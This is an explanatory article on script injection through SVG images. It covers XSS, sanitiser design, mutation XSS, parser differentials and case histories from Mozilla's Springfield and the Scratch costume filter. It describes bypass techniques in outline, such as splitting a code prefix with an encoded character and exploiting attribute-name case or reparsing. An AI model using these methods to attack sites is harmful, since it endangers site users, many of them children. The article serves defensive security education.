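# Script injection through SVG images, privileged programs, and the lesson for AI agents that read untrusted content

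## What an SVG file is and how it can run code

Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is an image format for two-dimensional drawings such as logos, icons, maps and diagrams. An SVG file is a text document that lists shapes and their positions, which a browser or another program uses to draw the picture. The file may also contain scripts, styles and links, so a program that displays a stranger's SVG may run that stranger's code. How much harm the code can do depends on what the program is allowed to do. AI agents, which are language models that pursue tasks by calling tools such as a browser or an e-mail account, face a related problem when they read text that strangers wrote.

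Work on SVG began in 1999, and Konqueror became the first browser to support it natively in 2004, according to the security researcher deGraaf (2014) in *SVG Exploiting Browsers without Image Parsing Bugs*. SVG played a small part on the web until drafts of HTML5 required browsers to accept it in many more places, including ordinary image tags. Heiderich, Frosch and colleagues (2011) observed in *Crouching Tiger*, an early academic study of SVG security, that people generally took SVG files for plain images. The slide deck *The Forbidden Image* (2011) warned website owners that accepting SVG uploads amounts to accepting uploads of HTML, the language of web pages.

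### A picture written as text

Formats such as PNG and JPEG store an image as a grid of coloured pixels. *Adding vector graphics to the web*, from Mozilla's MDN documentation for web developers, contrasts these raster images with vector images, which store definitions of shapes and paths. A raster image turns blocky when the reader zooms in because each pixel gets larger, while a vector image stays sharp because the computer recalculates the shapes at the new size. Raster images are still the better choice for photographs.

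These four lines describe a gold disc on a dark blue background:

```
<svg width="120" height="80">
  <rect width="120" height="80" fill="navy" />
  <circle cx="60" cy="40" r="25" fill="gold" />
</svg>
```

The first line opens a drawing 120 units wide and 80 high. The second fills it with a rectangle, and the third puts a circle of radius 25 at the centre. If the drawing is saved as its own file, the first line also needs a fixed attribute that identifies the markup as SVG. Anyone can type such a file, though most people use a drawing program and never see the text.

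The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the SVG standard. According to the *Introduction* to version 2, a standalone SVG file follows the rules of XML, a general notation of nested tags, while SVG code inside a web page follows the somewhat different rules of HTML.

In both cases the browser's parser first reads the text, recognises the tags and builds a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. For the file above, the tree has an svg element at the root with two children, a rectangle and a circle. The browser paints the picture from this tree. Scripts can also change the tree, so if a script recolours or deletes the circle, the picture changes at once. W3C's *Conformance Criteria*, another chapter of the standard, defines SVG by its DOM rather than by any one file format. Anyone checking an SVG for danger therefore has to know which tree the browser will build from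 the text.

### What the format may contain besides shapes

W3C designed SVG for interactive and animated drawings as well as still ones. Grida's *Untrusted SVG rendering*, a survey by a developer of design software, names seven features of the format that can lead to a running script. Together with ordinary references to outside files, they make up the active content of an SVG:

- Script elements hold JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. SVG 2 permits them inside every element, according to W3C's list of changes from the previous version.
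- Event handlers are attributes that tie code to an event, such as a click, a loading error or the start of an animation. Some of these events occur without any action by the viewer.
- An element named foreignObject holds a piece of HTML inside the drawing, and that HTML can bring its own scripts and embedded pages.
- Style sheets can import further style sheets and refer to images at outside addresses. Some older browsers also ran code from inside a style sheet.
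- Links lead to other pages, and the "address" of a link may itself consist of code, which the browser runs when somebody follows the link.
- References pull in pictures, or parts of other drawings, from elsewhere. A drawing that arrives this way can carry active content of its own.
- Animation elements change attributes over time without any script. An animation can even replace the address of a link after the file has loaded.

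All of these have legitimate uses. A chart that shows a value when the pointer rests on a bar needs an event handler, and a map may need links. The danger comes from the web's rules for what a script may do.

### Origins, cross-site scripting and HTTP leaks

A browser may run code from a bank in one tab and a game in the next. To keep sites apart, it gives each page an origin, which consists of the scheme (such as http or https), the host and the port. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the HTML Standard maintained by the browser makers' group WHATWG, includes examples in which the same host has different origins on ports 314 and 420, and over http and https. A script can read and change pages of its own origin, but the browser stops it from reading pages of another.

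The browser gives a script these rights based on the page it runs in, regardless of who wrote it. If an attacker gets code into one of the bank's pages, that code can do whatever the bank's own scripts can do for the logged-in customer, including reading the account and filling in and sending forms. Running an attacker's script inside a page that the victim's browser trusts is called cross-site scripting (XSS). In a comment on Distler's blog post *Sanitizing SVG* (2007), Sam Ruby identified the danger as code that runs "in the security context of the destination instead of the source".

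An HTTP leak does less damage and needs no script. It is content that makes the viewer's program contact an outside server, which reveals at least the viewer's network address. A familiar example is an e-mail that refers to a picture on the sender's server. When the recipient opens the message, the mail program fetches the picture, and the sender learns that somebody has read it.

### Three ways to display the same file

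Whether this active content works depends on how a page displays the file. W3C defines processing modes that differ in whether they allow scripts, external resources, animation and user interaction. The table compares three common ways to display an SVG, based on the W3C and WHATWG specifications and MDN's documentation.

| Way of displaying the file | Do scripts run? | Do outside resources load? | Can the surrounding page measure the drawing? |
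|---|---|---|---|
| Through an image tag | No | No | Only its outer size, not the shapes inside |
| Inserted into the page | Yes, though script elements stay idle after some methods of insertion | Yes | Yes, every shape |
| Opened as its own document | Yes | Yes | In its own tab there is no surrounding page; in a frame, only if page and file share an origin |

Web pages display pictures with an image tag. The HTML Standard requires the tag's source to be "neither paged nor scripted", so W3C expects browsers to process an SVG there in what it calls secure animated mode. In this mode, animations play, but scripts do not run, clicks on parts of the drawing have no effect, and the browser treats any attempt to fetch an outside file as a network error. Pictures stored inside the SVG file itself can still load. W3C's *SVG Integration* (2025) attributes these restrictions to the web's security model,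 under which including a picture in a page does not give it permission to run code.

The ban on outside resources protects privacy. Without it, a stranger could upload an SVG as a forum profile picture, and the browser of everyone who read the thread would send a request to the stranger's server. On a W3C mailing list, Robert O'Callahan explained Firefox's ban with a version of this concern, about sites that accept images from third parties and also have open redirectors, which are pages that forward a browser to any address. Holbert (2015), a Mozilla engineer, replied that there are undesirable cases even without a redirector.

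This protection depends on the browser enforcing it correctly. In 2007 Anne van Kesteren told Distler that an SVG in an image tag could do no more than a PNG. Distler replied with a counterexample that worked in a test version of the Opera browser, and van Kesteren conceded that this was a bug. In 2013 a commenter on WebKit's *&lt;image&gt; elements within SVGImage documents won't load*, a bug report for the engine behind Safari, noted that Internet Explorer loaded linked pictures inside SVG images, while Firefox did not. Mozilla's *SVG-as-an-image sends requests for external files* records a high-severity flaw from 2016 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 50.1. Browser makers now share tests for the rule that an SVG in an image tag must not load outside files. Chenney's *CSS Image Test* puts an SVG that refers to outside pictures in an image tag and checks that the pictures don't appear. Each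 of these faults was in a particular browser, so its maker could fix it for every website at once. The image tag remains the simplest safe choice for a site that only wants to show a stranger's drawing. Willison (2024), in *Mastodon discussion about sandboxing SVG data*, settled on it after asking other developers how to strip harmful parts from SVG files.

Inserting the file into the page removes that protection. The drawing's elements join the page's own DOM and, under W3C's rules, take on the page's processing mode, which for an ordinary web page means no restrictions. Their scripts run with the page's origin. Developers often insert markup through a property called innerHTML, which parses a string and puts the resulting elements into the page. According to WHATWG's *Scripting*, script elements inserted this way do not run by default. Event handlers still run, so a developer who tests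 innerHTML only with a script element may wrongly conclude that it is safe. MDN's *Element* page on the property calls it "probably the most common vector" for XSS.

A browser can also open an SVG as a separate document, either in a tab or in a frame within another page. The SVG can then run scripts, contain working links and load outside resources, like a web page, unless the embedding page restricts the frame. Willison demonstrated the difference with an SVG that contained a script. The script did nothing when the SVG was in an image tag, but it ran when he opened the same image in a new tab.

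On a website that accepts uploads, an image tag therefore stops an SVG's script from running in the page that shows the picture, but not when someone opens the file at its own address. If the site stores uploads under the same origin as its user accounts, an attacker can upload an SVG and send a victim a direct link to it. The victim's browser then opens the file as a document of that origin, and the script can act in the victim's account. Grida traces a recurring class of security advisories to sites that serve uploaded SVGs in this way. The script in Willison's demonstration could not do this, because he had encoded the file as text within the page, and the browser did not treat it as having the page's origin.

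### Why programs insert drawings anyway, and what a sanitiser does

Many programs cannot use the image tag because they need to work with the parts of a drawing. An editor has to find out which shape is under the pointer, how wide a line of text is, and where a group of shapes begins and ends. The browser provides these details only for elements in the page's DOM. A developer may also want an icon to change colour with the page's theme, or a shape to respond when the user selects it. According to MDN, the page's own style sheet can restyle an SVG in reaction to the user only if the SVG is inserted into the page's DOM. The image tag also displays a drawing that relies on an outside font without that font, and no error message appears.

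Two whiteboard programs in Grida's survey handle imported SVGs differently. Excalidraw displays the SVG as an image, so it can't access the SVG's parts. tldraw, which other developers can build into their own products, inserts the markup into the page. Until early 2026 it did so without cleaning files that users pasted or dropped. Its developers fixed this on 23 February 2026 by adding a sanitiser of about 640 lines.

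A sanitiser is code that removes the dangerous parts from untrusted markup and keeps the rest. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* distinguishes sanitising from escaping, which replaces HTML's special characters so that the browser shows the markup as plain text. Escaping works for a comment field but not for a drawing, because the user would see the source code instead of the picture.

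Most SVG sanitisers parse the text into a tree, check each element and attribute against a list, and delete whatever the list does not permit. tldraw's sanitiser rejects any document whose outermost element is not an svg element. It keeps links only if they lead to web or e-mail addresses, lets the drawing reuse parts of itself but not of other files, and removes animations that target an address. Distler's work in 2007 took the same approach, with a list of permitted elements he took from Ruby. Distler wrote that SVG was such a "gargantuan" specification that even the security of this limited subset made his head hurt.

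Browsers have begun to clean markup themselves. WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion* specifies a method called setHTML, which cleans markup while parsing it and always removes script elements and event handlers, whatever else the developer allows. By default it allows 19 SVG elements, including the basic shapes, paths, text and groups. It leaves out gradients, filters and animations, so a drawing program that needs them has to supply a longer list. MDN's *Element* page on setHTML still lists its availability as limited, because some of the most widely used browsers lack it. Programs that must work in every browser therefore need a library, most commonly DOMPurify, or their own code, and either one has to predict how the browser will read whatever it lets through.

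## Why filters and browsers disagree about what is dangerous

In the conference talk *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, Klein asks that a sanitiser's output be safe and also resemble the input. These goals conflict. A filter could block every script by returning a blank file for each upload, but safety is harder to achieve when the filter has to keep the drawing.

### What a safe filter has to achieve

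Let F be the filter and P the browser's parser. The filter turns an untrusted file x into cleaned text F(x), which the browser parses into the tree P(F(x)). F is safe only if, for every x, P(F(x)) contains no active content. Active content means anything that can start a script, as well as outside references if the site wants to prevent HTTP leaks.

The requirement covers every possible x, so an attacker can try any number of files and needs only one that works. Testing can find such a file but cannot prove that none exists. P also varies with the browser, its version, and where the text ends up in the page.

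After parsing the text and deleting what their rules forbid, most sanitisers write the remaining tree out as text again, which programmers call serialising. Suppose a site uses such a filter and a stranger's script still runs. The script may have been in the filter's tree all along, in a form that the rules did not forbid. It may have been missing from the filter's tree and appeared only because the browser built a different tree from the text. Other code may have altered the cleaned text, or made the browser parse it again in different surroundings. Or the file may have reached the browser without going through the filter at all. To exclude all of these, a filter has to meet four conditions:

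1. Completeness: the rules cover everything that can be dangerous.
2. Agreement: the filter reads the text as the browser does.
3. Stability: nothing changes or reparses the cleaned result afterwards.
4. Coverage: every path to the screen passes through the filter.

Security researchers call a breach of agreement a parser differential, meaning that two programs read the same text as different structures. The maintainers of a sanitiser can work on completeness and agreement, but stability and coverage depend largely on the developers who build it into their programs.

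### Matching patterns in text

The simplest filters search the text for suspicious strings without building a tree. They usually use regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns of characters, and either delete what they find or reject the file. Klein's talk shows a home-made example that deletes single quotation marks, parentheses and the word "alert". Security testers often prove that their script ran by making it open an alert box, so this filter blocks the usual demonstration but leaves most of the danger in place. Klein, Barber and colleagues studied hand-written sanitisers and call them "notoriously difficult to implement securely".

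SVG can run scripts in so many ways that a denylist, a list of what to remove, is hard to complete. The package sanitize-svg, a small filter meant to prevent XSS, looked for literal script tags and event handlers, which are only two of the seven routes in Grida's survey. OSV's *CVE-2023-22461* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that attackers could bypass the list and rates the flaw's severity 7.6 out of 10. Version 0.4.0 fixed it.

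The PHP library svg-sanitizer checked link addresses only when the attribute's name was in lower case. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55166* (2025), links to code and to outside sites got through if the name contained capitals. XML treats names that differ in capitals as different names, but an HTML parser converts attribute names to lower case, so these links could start working once a page included the drawing. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.22.0, in August 2025.

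Programmers often explain such failures by saying that markup is nested and that regular expressions cannot handle nesting. The second claim is a correct result from computer science about regular expressions in the strict sense. Such an expression is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, say k. There are k + 1 different inputs made up of 0 to k opening tags, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If both are then followed by just enough closing tags to balance one of them, the machine must accept both or reject both, although only one is balanced. No such expression can therefore check nesting of unlimited depth.

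Nesting did not cause the failures of sanitize-svg and svg-sanitizer. The rules of sanitize-svg were incomplete, and svg-sanitizer compared names too literally. A filter can also find an opening script tag without knowing where the element closes. Escaping needs only simple pattern replacement, and the result is safe as ordinary page text however deeply the original was nested.

Nesting matters because the elements that are open can determine whether the browser reads a run of characters as a tag or as plain text. In ordinary HTML, the contents of a style element are plain text, but if the style element belongs to an SVG, the browser looks for tags inside it. A filter has to keep track of the open elements to apply the right rule, and a fixed pattern cannot do that. The usual explanation is therefore right that patterns are too weak, but even a parser that handles nesting perfectly will fail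 if its list of what is dangerous has gaps or if its rules differ from the browser's.

### Three checks and an unsaved file

Mozilla used both patterns and a proper sanitiser in Springfield, the system through which its editors manage sites such as firefox.com. Editors can upload SVGs, and Springfield serves them from the same origin as its administration pages. The researcher retrymp3 (2026), in *Bypassing a 3 layer SVG sanitizer*, describes three checks that each upload had to pass:

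- A pattern search went through the raw file for script tags, event handlers, embedded HTML and the prefix that marks an address as code.
- An XML parser decoded the file, and the check rejected script and foreignObject elements and any attribute whose value contained that prefix.
- A sanitiser called py-svg-hush parsed the drawing and rewrote it without the unsafe parts.

The researcher uploaded an SVG image containing a link to code and split the prefix that marks the link as code with an encoded character that browsers drop from addresses. The pattern search examined the encoded text, and the XML check examined the decoded text, which still contained the character, so neither found the prefix in one piece. A browser would drop the character and restore the prefix, and only the browser's interpretation determined whether a script would run.

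That should not have mattered, because py-svg-hush does not search for strings and could clean such a link however it was encoded. But Springfield used the sanitiser's result only to check whether parsing had failed, and then stored the original upload. The early checks had already broken the condition of agreement, and coverage failed at the last step because visitors received the original file instead of the sanitised one.

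An attacker needed permission to upload images, and the victim had to open the file and click. Even so, an editor with few rights could have used the flaw to act in an administrator's session. After the report in April 2026, Mozilla changed the code to save the cleaned file and added a test for encoded addresses.

The fix introduced a smaller problem. The sanitiser indents nested elements, so a harmless but deeply nested file of about 34 kilobytes could grow to about 46 megabytes on disk. Springfield had checked the upload's size only before cleaning, so Mozilla then applied the limit to the cleaned file as well.

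### A real parser and a list of what may stay

Security specialists now recommend combining a real parser with an allowlist, which lists the only things to keep, and few would defend a denylist of strings. A denylist filter lets through any element that its author forgot or that a browser added later. An allowlist filter removes any element missing from its list, so an omission can at worst damage the drawing.

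Salesforce's *SVG Allowlist for Lightning Web Security*, for example, names 44 elements, including the basic shapes, gradients, text and groups, and the software removes every other element from the drawing. The list leaves out script, foreignObject and any general-purpose animation element, but it includes links, images and the element that reuses parts of other drawings. These are safe only with the right attributes, some of which hold addresses that follow their own rules. An allowlist therefore makes it much easier to build a complete filter, but someone still has to understand everything it allows.

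DOMPurify, the best-known sanitiser of this type, comes from the security firm Cure53 and handles HTML, SVG and MathML, a notation for mathematical formulas. It normally runs in the visitor's browser and uses that browser's own parser, which avoids disagreements caused by using two different parsers. The filter and the page can still read the text differently, because most developers call DOMPurify in a way that makes the browser parse the text twice.

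### Mutation XSS: how clean text becomes dangerous

DOMPurify usually returns a string, which the developer then inserts into the page through innerHTML. Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* breaks this process into six steps. The sanitiser takes the input, parses it, removes forbidden elements and serialises the rest. The innerHTML assignment then parses that string and inserts the new elements into the page. The HTML is therefore parsed twice, in steps two and five, and the two parses may produce different trees.

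One reason is that browsers repair faulty markup instead of rejecting it. Consider a block of text that an author has put directly inside a table, where HTML does not allow it:

```
<table><div>Opening hours</div></table>
```

The browser moves the block in front of the table, so the serialised tree looks like this:

```
<div>Opening hours</div><table></table>
```

This example is harmless. But HTML parsers make many such repairs, and they treat the contents of some elements as text in one place and as markup in another. An attacker can look for a combination in which a repair moves inert text to a place where the parser reads it as a tag. Browser makers can't simply remove the repairs, because many websites contain faulty markup and would stop working.

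Mutation XSS attacks use text that is safe when the sanitiser parses it but unsafe when the browser parses it again. *mXSS Attacks*, by Heiderich and colleagues, popularised the class and distinguished seven kinds, only one of which was already known. According to the paper, server-side filters have difficulty with these attacks because the text is harmless when the server sends it, so a rule strict enough to catch it would break many legitimate sites. Those early attacks relied on browser faults that browser makers later fixed. In later attacks, the sanitiser parses the text first, and then the browser parses it.

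Where the input is parsed also affects the result. DOMPurify and most other sanitisers parse it in an empty document of their own, whereas innerHTML parses it inside a particular element of the page. Even in the same place, the result can depend on whether scripts are on. The parser treats the contents of the noscript element, which holds a message for visitors without JavaScript, as text if scripts are on and as markup if they are off. A sanitiser that works with scripts off can therefore parse the element differently from nearly every visitor's browser.

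An application can also undo the sanitiser's work by editing the cleaned markup before sending it on. *mXSS Explained*, a reference by the code-analysis company Sonar, calls this "desanitization". Even a small edit can change how the browser parses everything after it.

Two flaws that DOMPurify's maintainers fixed in 2026 show how hard it is for a library to ensure that its output stays safe when a page uses it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026) describes a protective pattern that covered some elements with text-only contents but omitted five others. If a developer placed DOMPurify's output inside one of the omitted elements, a script could run. The pattern was effectively a small denylist inside a library built on an allowlist. Debian's *CVE-2026-65914* describes a closely related flaw, in which clean markup became dangerous after a page wrapped it in a special element and parsed it again.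 Version 3.3.2 fixed both.

The third flaw arose even though DOMPurify had returned a finished tree instead of a string. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41239* (2026) concerns pages built with template frameworks such as Vue 2, which search a page for expressions in double braces and run them as code. DOMPurify has an option for stripping these expressions, but it did not fully work when the library returned a tree. The browser treated the remaining expressions as plain text, but the framework could then run them. DOMPurify 3.4.0 fixed this in April 2026.

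### An experiment with twelve million fragments

Klein's talk was based on *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), in which Klein and Johns asked whether a sanitiser on a server can be both secure and accurate, meaning that it removes nothing harmless. Its task is harder than DOMPurify's usual one because it must produce text without knowing which browser will parse it or where in the page it will go.

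The researchers picked 47 elements with complicated parsing rules from the HTML specification, then wrote a generator called MutaGen. It starts with one of three simple pieces of markup that run a script and surrounds it with up to 25 random additions, such as an opening tag, a comment or an attribute that encloses everything so far. Every sanitiser should recognise the three starting pieces, so a failure would normally mean that the sanitiser had misread the markup, not that its filtering rules had a gap.

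MutaGen produced 12 million different fragments. Klein and Johns ran them through 11 sanitisers written for five programming languages, all of which use a real HTML parser. They tested the default settings and, where the library supported them, permissive settings that allowed all the elements and attributes in the experiment. They then loaded the outputs that still contained the script into Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, and recorded whether it ran. This took 14.5 days on a 64-core server.

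Scripts got past nine of the 11 sanitisers, all except sanitize-html, for JavaScript, and loofah, for Ruby. Six of the nine failed with default settings and three only with permissive ones. Klein and Johns listed 16 separate bypasses in the seven failing libraries that still had maintainers, but did not itemise those in the two abandoned ones. The maintainers had fixed most of the reported flaws by the time the paper was published.

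Without any cleaning, 855,290 of the fragments ran a script. Another 19,843 were harmless as written and became dangerous only after a sanitiser had processed them. DOMPurify made some of these dangerous when it ran on a server with version 19 of jsdom, a library that does the parsing a browser would otherwise do. jsdom sometimes turned escaped characters back into live tags when it wrote out the result. Version 20 of jsdom had already fixed this, but updating DOMPurify did not update jsdom. Klein and Johns found projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs that still used the vulnerable combination. Both organisations have since fixed the problem.

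Klein and Johns measured agreement directly by comparing each sanitiser's tree with the browser's. They listed every path from the root to an end point in each tree. If the trees have n₁ and n₂ paths and share c of them, their similarity is c / (n₁ + n₂ − c), which is 1 for identical trees and 0 for trees with no path in common. The table compares this score with the number of fragments that ran a script after cleaning.

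| Sanitiser | Similarity to Chromium's tree | Scripts run, default settings | Scripts run, permissive settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with newer jsdom | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | Not tested |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

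In these results, the more accurate libraries were not always safer. rgrove/sanitize matched Chromium almost perfectly but still let scripts through in permissive settings, while loofah misread most of its input and let nothing through. Loofah was safer because, like sanitize-html, it escapes everything it has read as text when it writes its output. If either library mistakes a tag for text, the visitor sees stray characters and no script runs. Klein and Johns estimate that consistent escaping would have prevented 14 of their 16 bypasses.

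A filter that rewrites its input can be safe even if it parses that input differently from the browser. Let P be the browser's parser, Q the sanitiser's parser, C its cleaning step and S its serialiser, so that F(x) = S(C(Q(x))). Suppose the output is so unambiguous that the browser always rebuilds the tree the sanitiser wrote, which means that P(S(T)) = T for every cleaned tree T. Then P(F(x)) = C(Q(x)), and this tree is harmless as long as the cleaning rules are complete, however badly Q misread the original, though the misreading may damage some harmless drawings. A filter that only accepts or rejects a file, as Springfield's early checks did, must parse the file as the browser does, because the browser will read the original text.

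Results from the permissive settings may overstate the risk, since few sites would allow every element at once. Klein and Johns reply that most of the bypasses needed only one or two extra elements, and that real sites do change the defaults. DOMPurify's result of zero bypasses may understate the risk, because MutaGen did not generate style rules or scripts with tricky syntax, and the 2026 flaws were found in later versions of the library.

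Even a perfect implementation of the specification would not have matched every browser. When the researchers inserted the raw fragments the way innerHTML does, about 669,000 ran a script in Chromium and in WebKit, but only about 498,000 did in Firefox, whose parser departed from the standard. A server-side sanitiser has no information about which of these browsers the visitor uses, and Klein and Johns conclude that it cannot be both accurate and secure.

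The same weakness appears in filters unrelated to SVG. *WAFFLED* (2025) examines web application firewalls, which inspect requests on their way to a website and block those that look like attacks. Its generator leaves the attack unaltered and changes only the structure of the request around it, to find requests that the firewall fails to parse properly and lets through but that the website's software can still parse. Sonar's *Sanitize Client-Side* reports bypasses that affected most sanitisers written in PHP and traces them to a common cause, the parsing algorithm.

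### Cleaning inside the browser

The browser's Sanitizer API, which includes the setHTML method, avoids the second parse. Braun, who helped specify it, first wanted a function that took a string and returned a clean one, as DOMPurify does. That version never shipped because a developer could have inserted the returned string anywhere, including in a context that changed its meaning.

In the final design, a developer calls setHTML on the element that will hold the content. The browser parses the text once, using the rules for that element, removes what the settings forbid, and puts the resulting tree into the page. The method returns nothing, so there is no serialised text to parse again. MDN warns that developers can still undo the protection by reading the cleaned content back out as a string and inserting it elsewhere through innerHTML.

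A built-in sanitiser also "stays in sync with the parser by definition", according to Alfy (2026), a web developer, while the maintainers of a library have to keep up with every browser release. For example, the November 2026 notes for a test version of Safari, copied in Releasebot's *Safari Updates & Release Notes* (2026), include corrections to how the browser parses markup inserted into SVG elements. The maintainers of a separate filter would have to notice each such change and work out whether it mattered.

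Even a sanitiser built into the browser can disagree with the rest of the browser about what is dangerous. Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome's Sanitizer API* (2026) describes two such flaws in Chrome 146. In one, the sanitiser compared an attribute's name with a fixed string, but Chrome's SVG code accepted other spellings of that name, so an animation could still give a link a dangerous address. In the other, the sanitiser ignored an address because it was invalid, and a later step in the browser rewrote it into a valid address that contained code.

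Neither flaw involved a second parse of the markup. An attribute's value can have its own syntax, and browsers use separate code to read addresses, animations and styles. A sanitiser inside the browser has to interpret values the same way as all of that code, as well as matching the HTML parser. The address that changed after the check also broke the stability condition, even though the text never left the browser.

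Three days after the report of 26 February 2026, Chrome's developers had a patch that made the browser check the attribute name with the same code that interprets it. Two days later they replaced the faulty address check with one that recognises the code prefix even in an invalid address. Both fixes reached users in Chrome 147 on 7 April.

### The case for a well-kept sanitiser

Maintained sanitisers have a better record than the list of bypasses suggests. With a newer jsdom and default settings, DOMPurify withstood all 12 million fragments. Its maintainers have added specific defences against mutation, and Searchlight Cyber judges that these have made the library safe for now, though another bypass remains possible in theory. When a researcher finds a flaw in DOMPurify, one repair protects every site that installs the update, whereas a flaw in a home-made filter may go unnoticed for years.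 *Intent to Ship*, the proposal by Google's developers to release the built-in version in Chrome, similarly argues that a sanitiser that is part of the browser is easier to harden and keep up to date.

The argument depends on how well sanitisers are maintained. Klein and Johns found two, based on Google's abandoned Caja project, that developers had downloaded about 41 million times in total, and nobody was left to receive a report about either. They also describe how the maintainer of Bleach, a Python sanitiser, gave it up because the parser it relied on was no longer maintained. Website developers must install most library updates by hand, and many are slow to do so, while browsers update automatically. Scratch, the children's programming environment, is an example of a project where a single image filter needed years of repairs.

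Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standardised Sanitizer API, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. The support table at web.dev lists Chrome and Edge from version 146, and no version of Safari. The developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, have declared their support for the proposal, and Lee (2025) opened a request to implement it, *Implement Sanitizer API*, in December. Developers who still need DOMPurify can avoid the second parse by having it return a tree instead of a string, but Searchlight Cyber reports that few do. Servers that clean uploads have no equivalent of setHTML because they can only send text. Klein and Johns therefore advise a second defence that still works when the filter fails.

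## Scratch from 2019 to 2026: one image filter repaired again and again

Scratch is a free programming environment that MIT developed mainly for children aged eight to 16, who build games and animations by snapping blocks together. By 2021 it had more than 70 million registered users in 150 countries, according to *Exploiting Scratch with a malicious image* (2021), an article by the Norwegian security company mnemonic. Users publish projects on the Scratch website, and anyone can open a published project in the editor to see how it works. The pictures used for a project's characters are called costumes, and many are SVG files. A child who opens a stranger's project therefore also loads any SVGs it contains.

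Scratch's source code is public, so outsiders can follow each change to the filter that cleans SVG files. GarboMuffin, who develops a modified version of Scratch called TurboWarp, traced the changes in *The woes of sanitizing SVGs* (2026) and concluded that the approach is "doomed". That post is the main source for the order of the repairs from 2019 to 2025. Most of the evidence for the attacks and repairs of 2026 comes from users' posts on the Scratch forums.

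### Measuring a drawing inside the page

Scratch needs each costume's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its shapes. For example, an SVG file might declare a drawing 120 units wide and 80 high but contain only a disc of radius 25 centred at (60, 40). The disc spans 35 to 85 horizontally and 15 to 65 vertically, so its bounding box is 50 by 50. A page that shows the file through an image tag can read only the declared size. To get the bounding box, Scratch's developers had to put the drawing into the page's DOM.

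To measure a drawing, the code that mnemonic examined copied it, attached the copy to the page, read the copy's bounding box from the browser, and then removed the copy, even if the measurement had failed. In 2020 Scratch measured a drawing this way if it came from Scratch 2, the previous version, or had no view box, the attribute that states which area of the drawing to show.

Although the copy was in the page's DOM only briefly, its event handlers could run with the rights of the Scratch website, its style rules applied, and the browser began to fetch any outside files it referred to. Removing the copy could not undo scripts that had already run or requests that the browser had already sent.

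### From one pattern to DOMPurify

In 2019 Scratch's developers added a regular expression that found script elements and emptied them. This denylist had only one entry and left open the other ways to run a script.

mnemonic's researcher first tested an old version of Scratch Desktop, the edition that users install on their own computers, with a copy of the company's logo that contained a script element. Nothing happened, for two separate reasons. The logo had a view box, so Scratch did not measure it inside the page, and the pattern would have emptied the script element anyway. When the researcher used a file that Scratch did measure and put the code in an event handler, the code ran.

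The forum user apple502j had disclosed this flaw on 21 October 2020, and it became CVE-2020-7750. NVD's *CVE-2020-7750*, the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, traces it to a loading function that did not escape the SVG properly, which let an attacker insert arbitrary elements into the DOM through the measuring step. The advisory, which a user reposted in the forum thread *Critical Bug in SVG Renderer, Update Scratch App ASAP!* (2020), rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10. Scratch's developers fixed the flaw by running costumes through DOMPurify. The version number of the first fixed release contains the date 19 October, two days before the disclosure.

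Updating the website protected its users, but other copies of Scratch had to be updated separately. The advisory told Scratch Desktop users to install version 3.17.1 and to avoid the Microsoft Store, which still offered an older version. People who maintained modified versions of Scratch had to get the new code and rebuild their programs. apple502j warned that one of these versions, Scratux, had not been updated since May. Forkphorus, another program that plays Scratch projects, needed its own repair for a similar flaw.

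These delays mattered because attackers could use the repair to find the flaw. In 2021, mnemonic's researcher searched for a ready-made attack and found none, but the advisory, the repair's code and a public list of the vulnerable functions were enough to build one.

### Outside references and style sheets

DOMPurify's main task is to stop scripts, not references to pictures on other servers, which many web pages include legitimately. In a Scratch costume, however, such a reference is an HTTP leak that affects every child who opens the project. In 2022 Scratch's developers added a rule that removed links to outside files.

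Style sheets were still a problem. A style sheet inside an SVG is written in CSS, which has its own grammar, and an SVG parser treats the whole sheet as a single piece of text. So a rule that inspects the links on elements will not find an address inside that text. In 2023 the developers added a CSS parser, which breaks a style sheet into rules and values that the filter can examine separately.

CSS can refer to an outside file in several ways, such as importing another style sheet or filling an area with a picture. The 2023 repair did not cover all of them, and the developers widened the checks in 2025. By then Scratch had needed three repairs in four years for the same kind of harm, and each had left some way of referring to an outside file unchecked.

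### The costume editor's separate path

The gap that GarboMuffin dates to 2024 was different because Scratch passed unfiltered costumes to Paper.js, the vector drawing library that its costume editor uses. Paper.js has its own code for reading SVG files, and a script that DOMPurify would have deleted could run when somebody opened the costume in the editor. Mozilla made a similar mistake in Springfield, where a working sanitiser cleaned each file but the program then used the original.

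In spring 2026 GarboMuffin published a separate disclosure about a script flaw in the costume editor, which appears to be the same gap. Forum users quoted it in the thread *Custom project page colors/styles in ordinary scratch (plus more things)*. According to the quoted passage, every version of Scratch Desktop up to the latest, 3.31.1, could run a stranger's code when a user opened the costume editor in a malicious project. Versions up to 3.29.1 could also do so when a user imported a malicious SVG. Scratch's developers had evidently fixed the import flaw in a later release but not the one in the editor.

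Some users in the thread expected one repair to the sanitiser to fix both this flaw and the page decorations they were discussing. Another user replied that the sanitiser removed all JavaScript wherever Scratch applied it, but that Scratch seemed to have forgotten to apply it in some places. This diagnosis fits GarboMuffin's account, and the later repairs supported it, since the script flaw disappeared months before the decorations did.

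### The attacks on accounts

Around 5 May 2026, users began to report that strangers had taken over their accounts. ScodexPerson gave the fullest description in *The 'Canvas/costume virus/hack' explained*. A project asked visitors to click "see inside" and open the costume or backdrop editor. If they did, a script ran that could delete or replace their projects, rewrite their profile and post comments in their name. In Scratch Desktop, the script could also run programs on the computer. Another user in the thread explained that playing a project was safe as long as the player did not open the editor.

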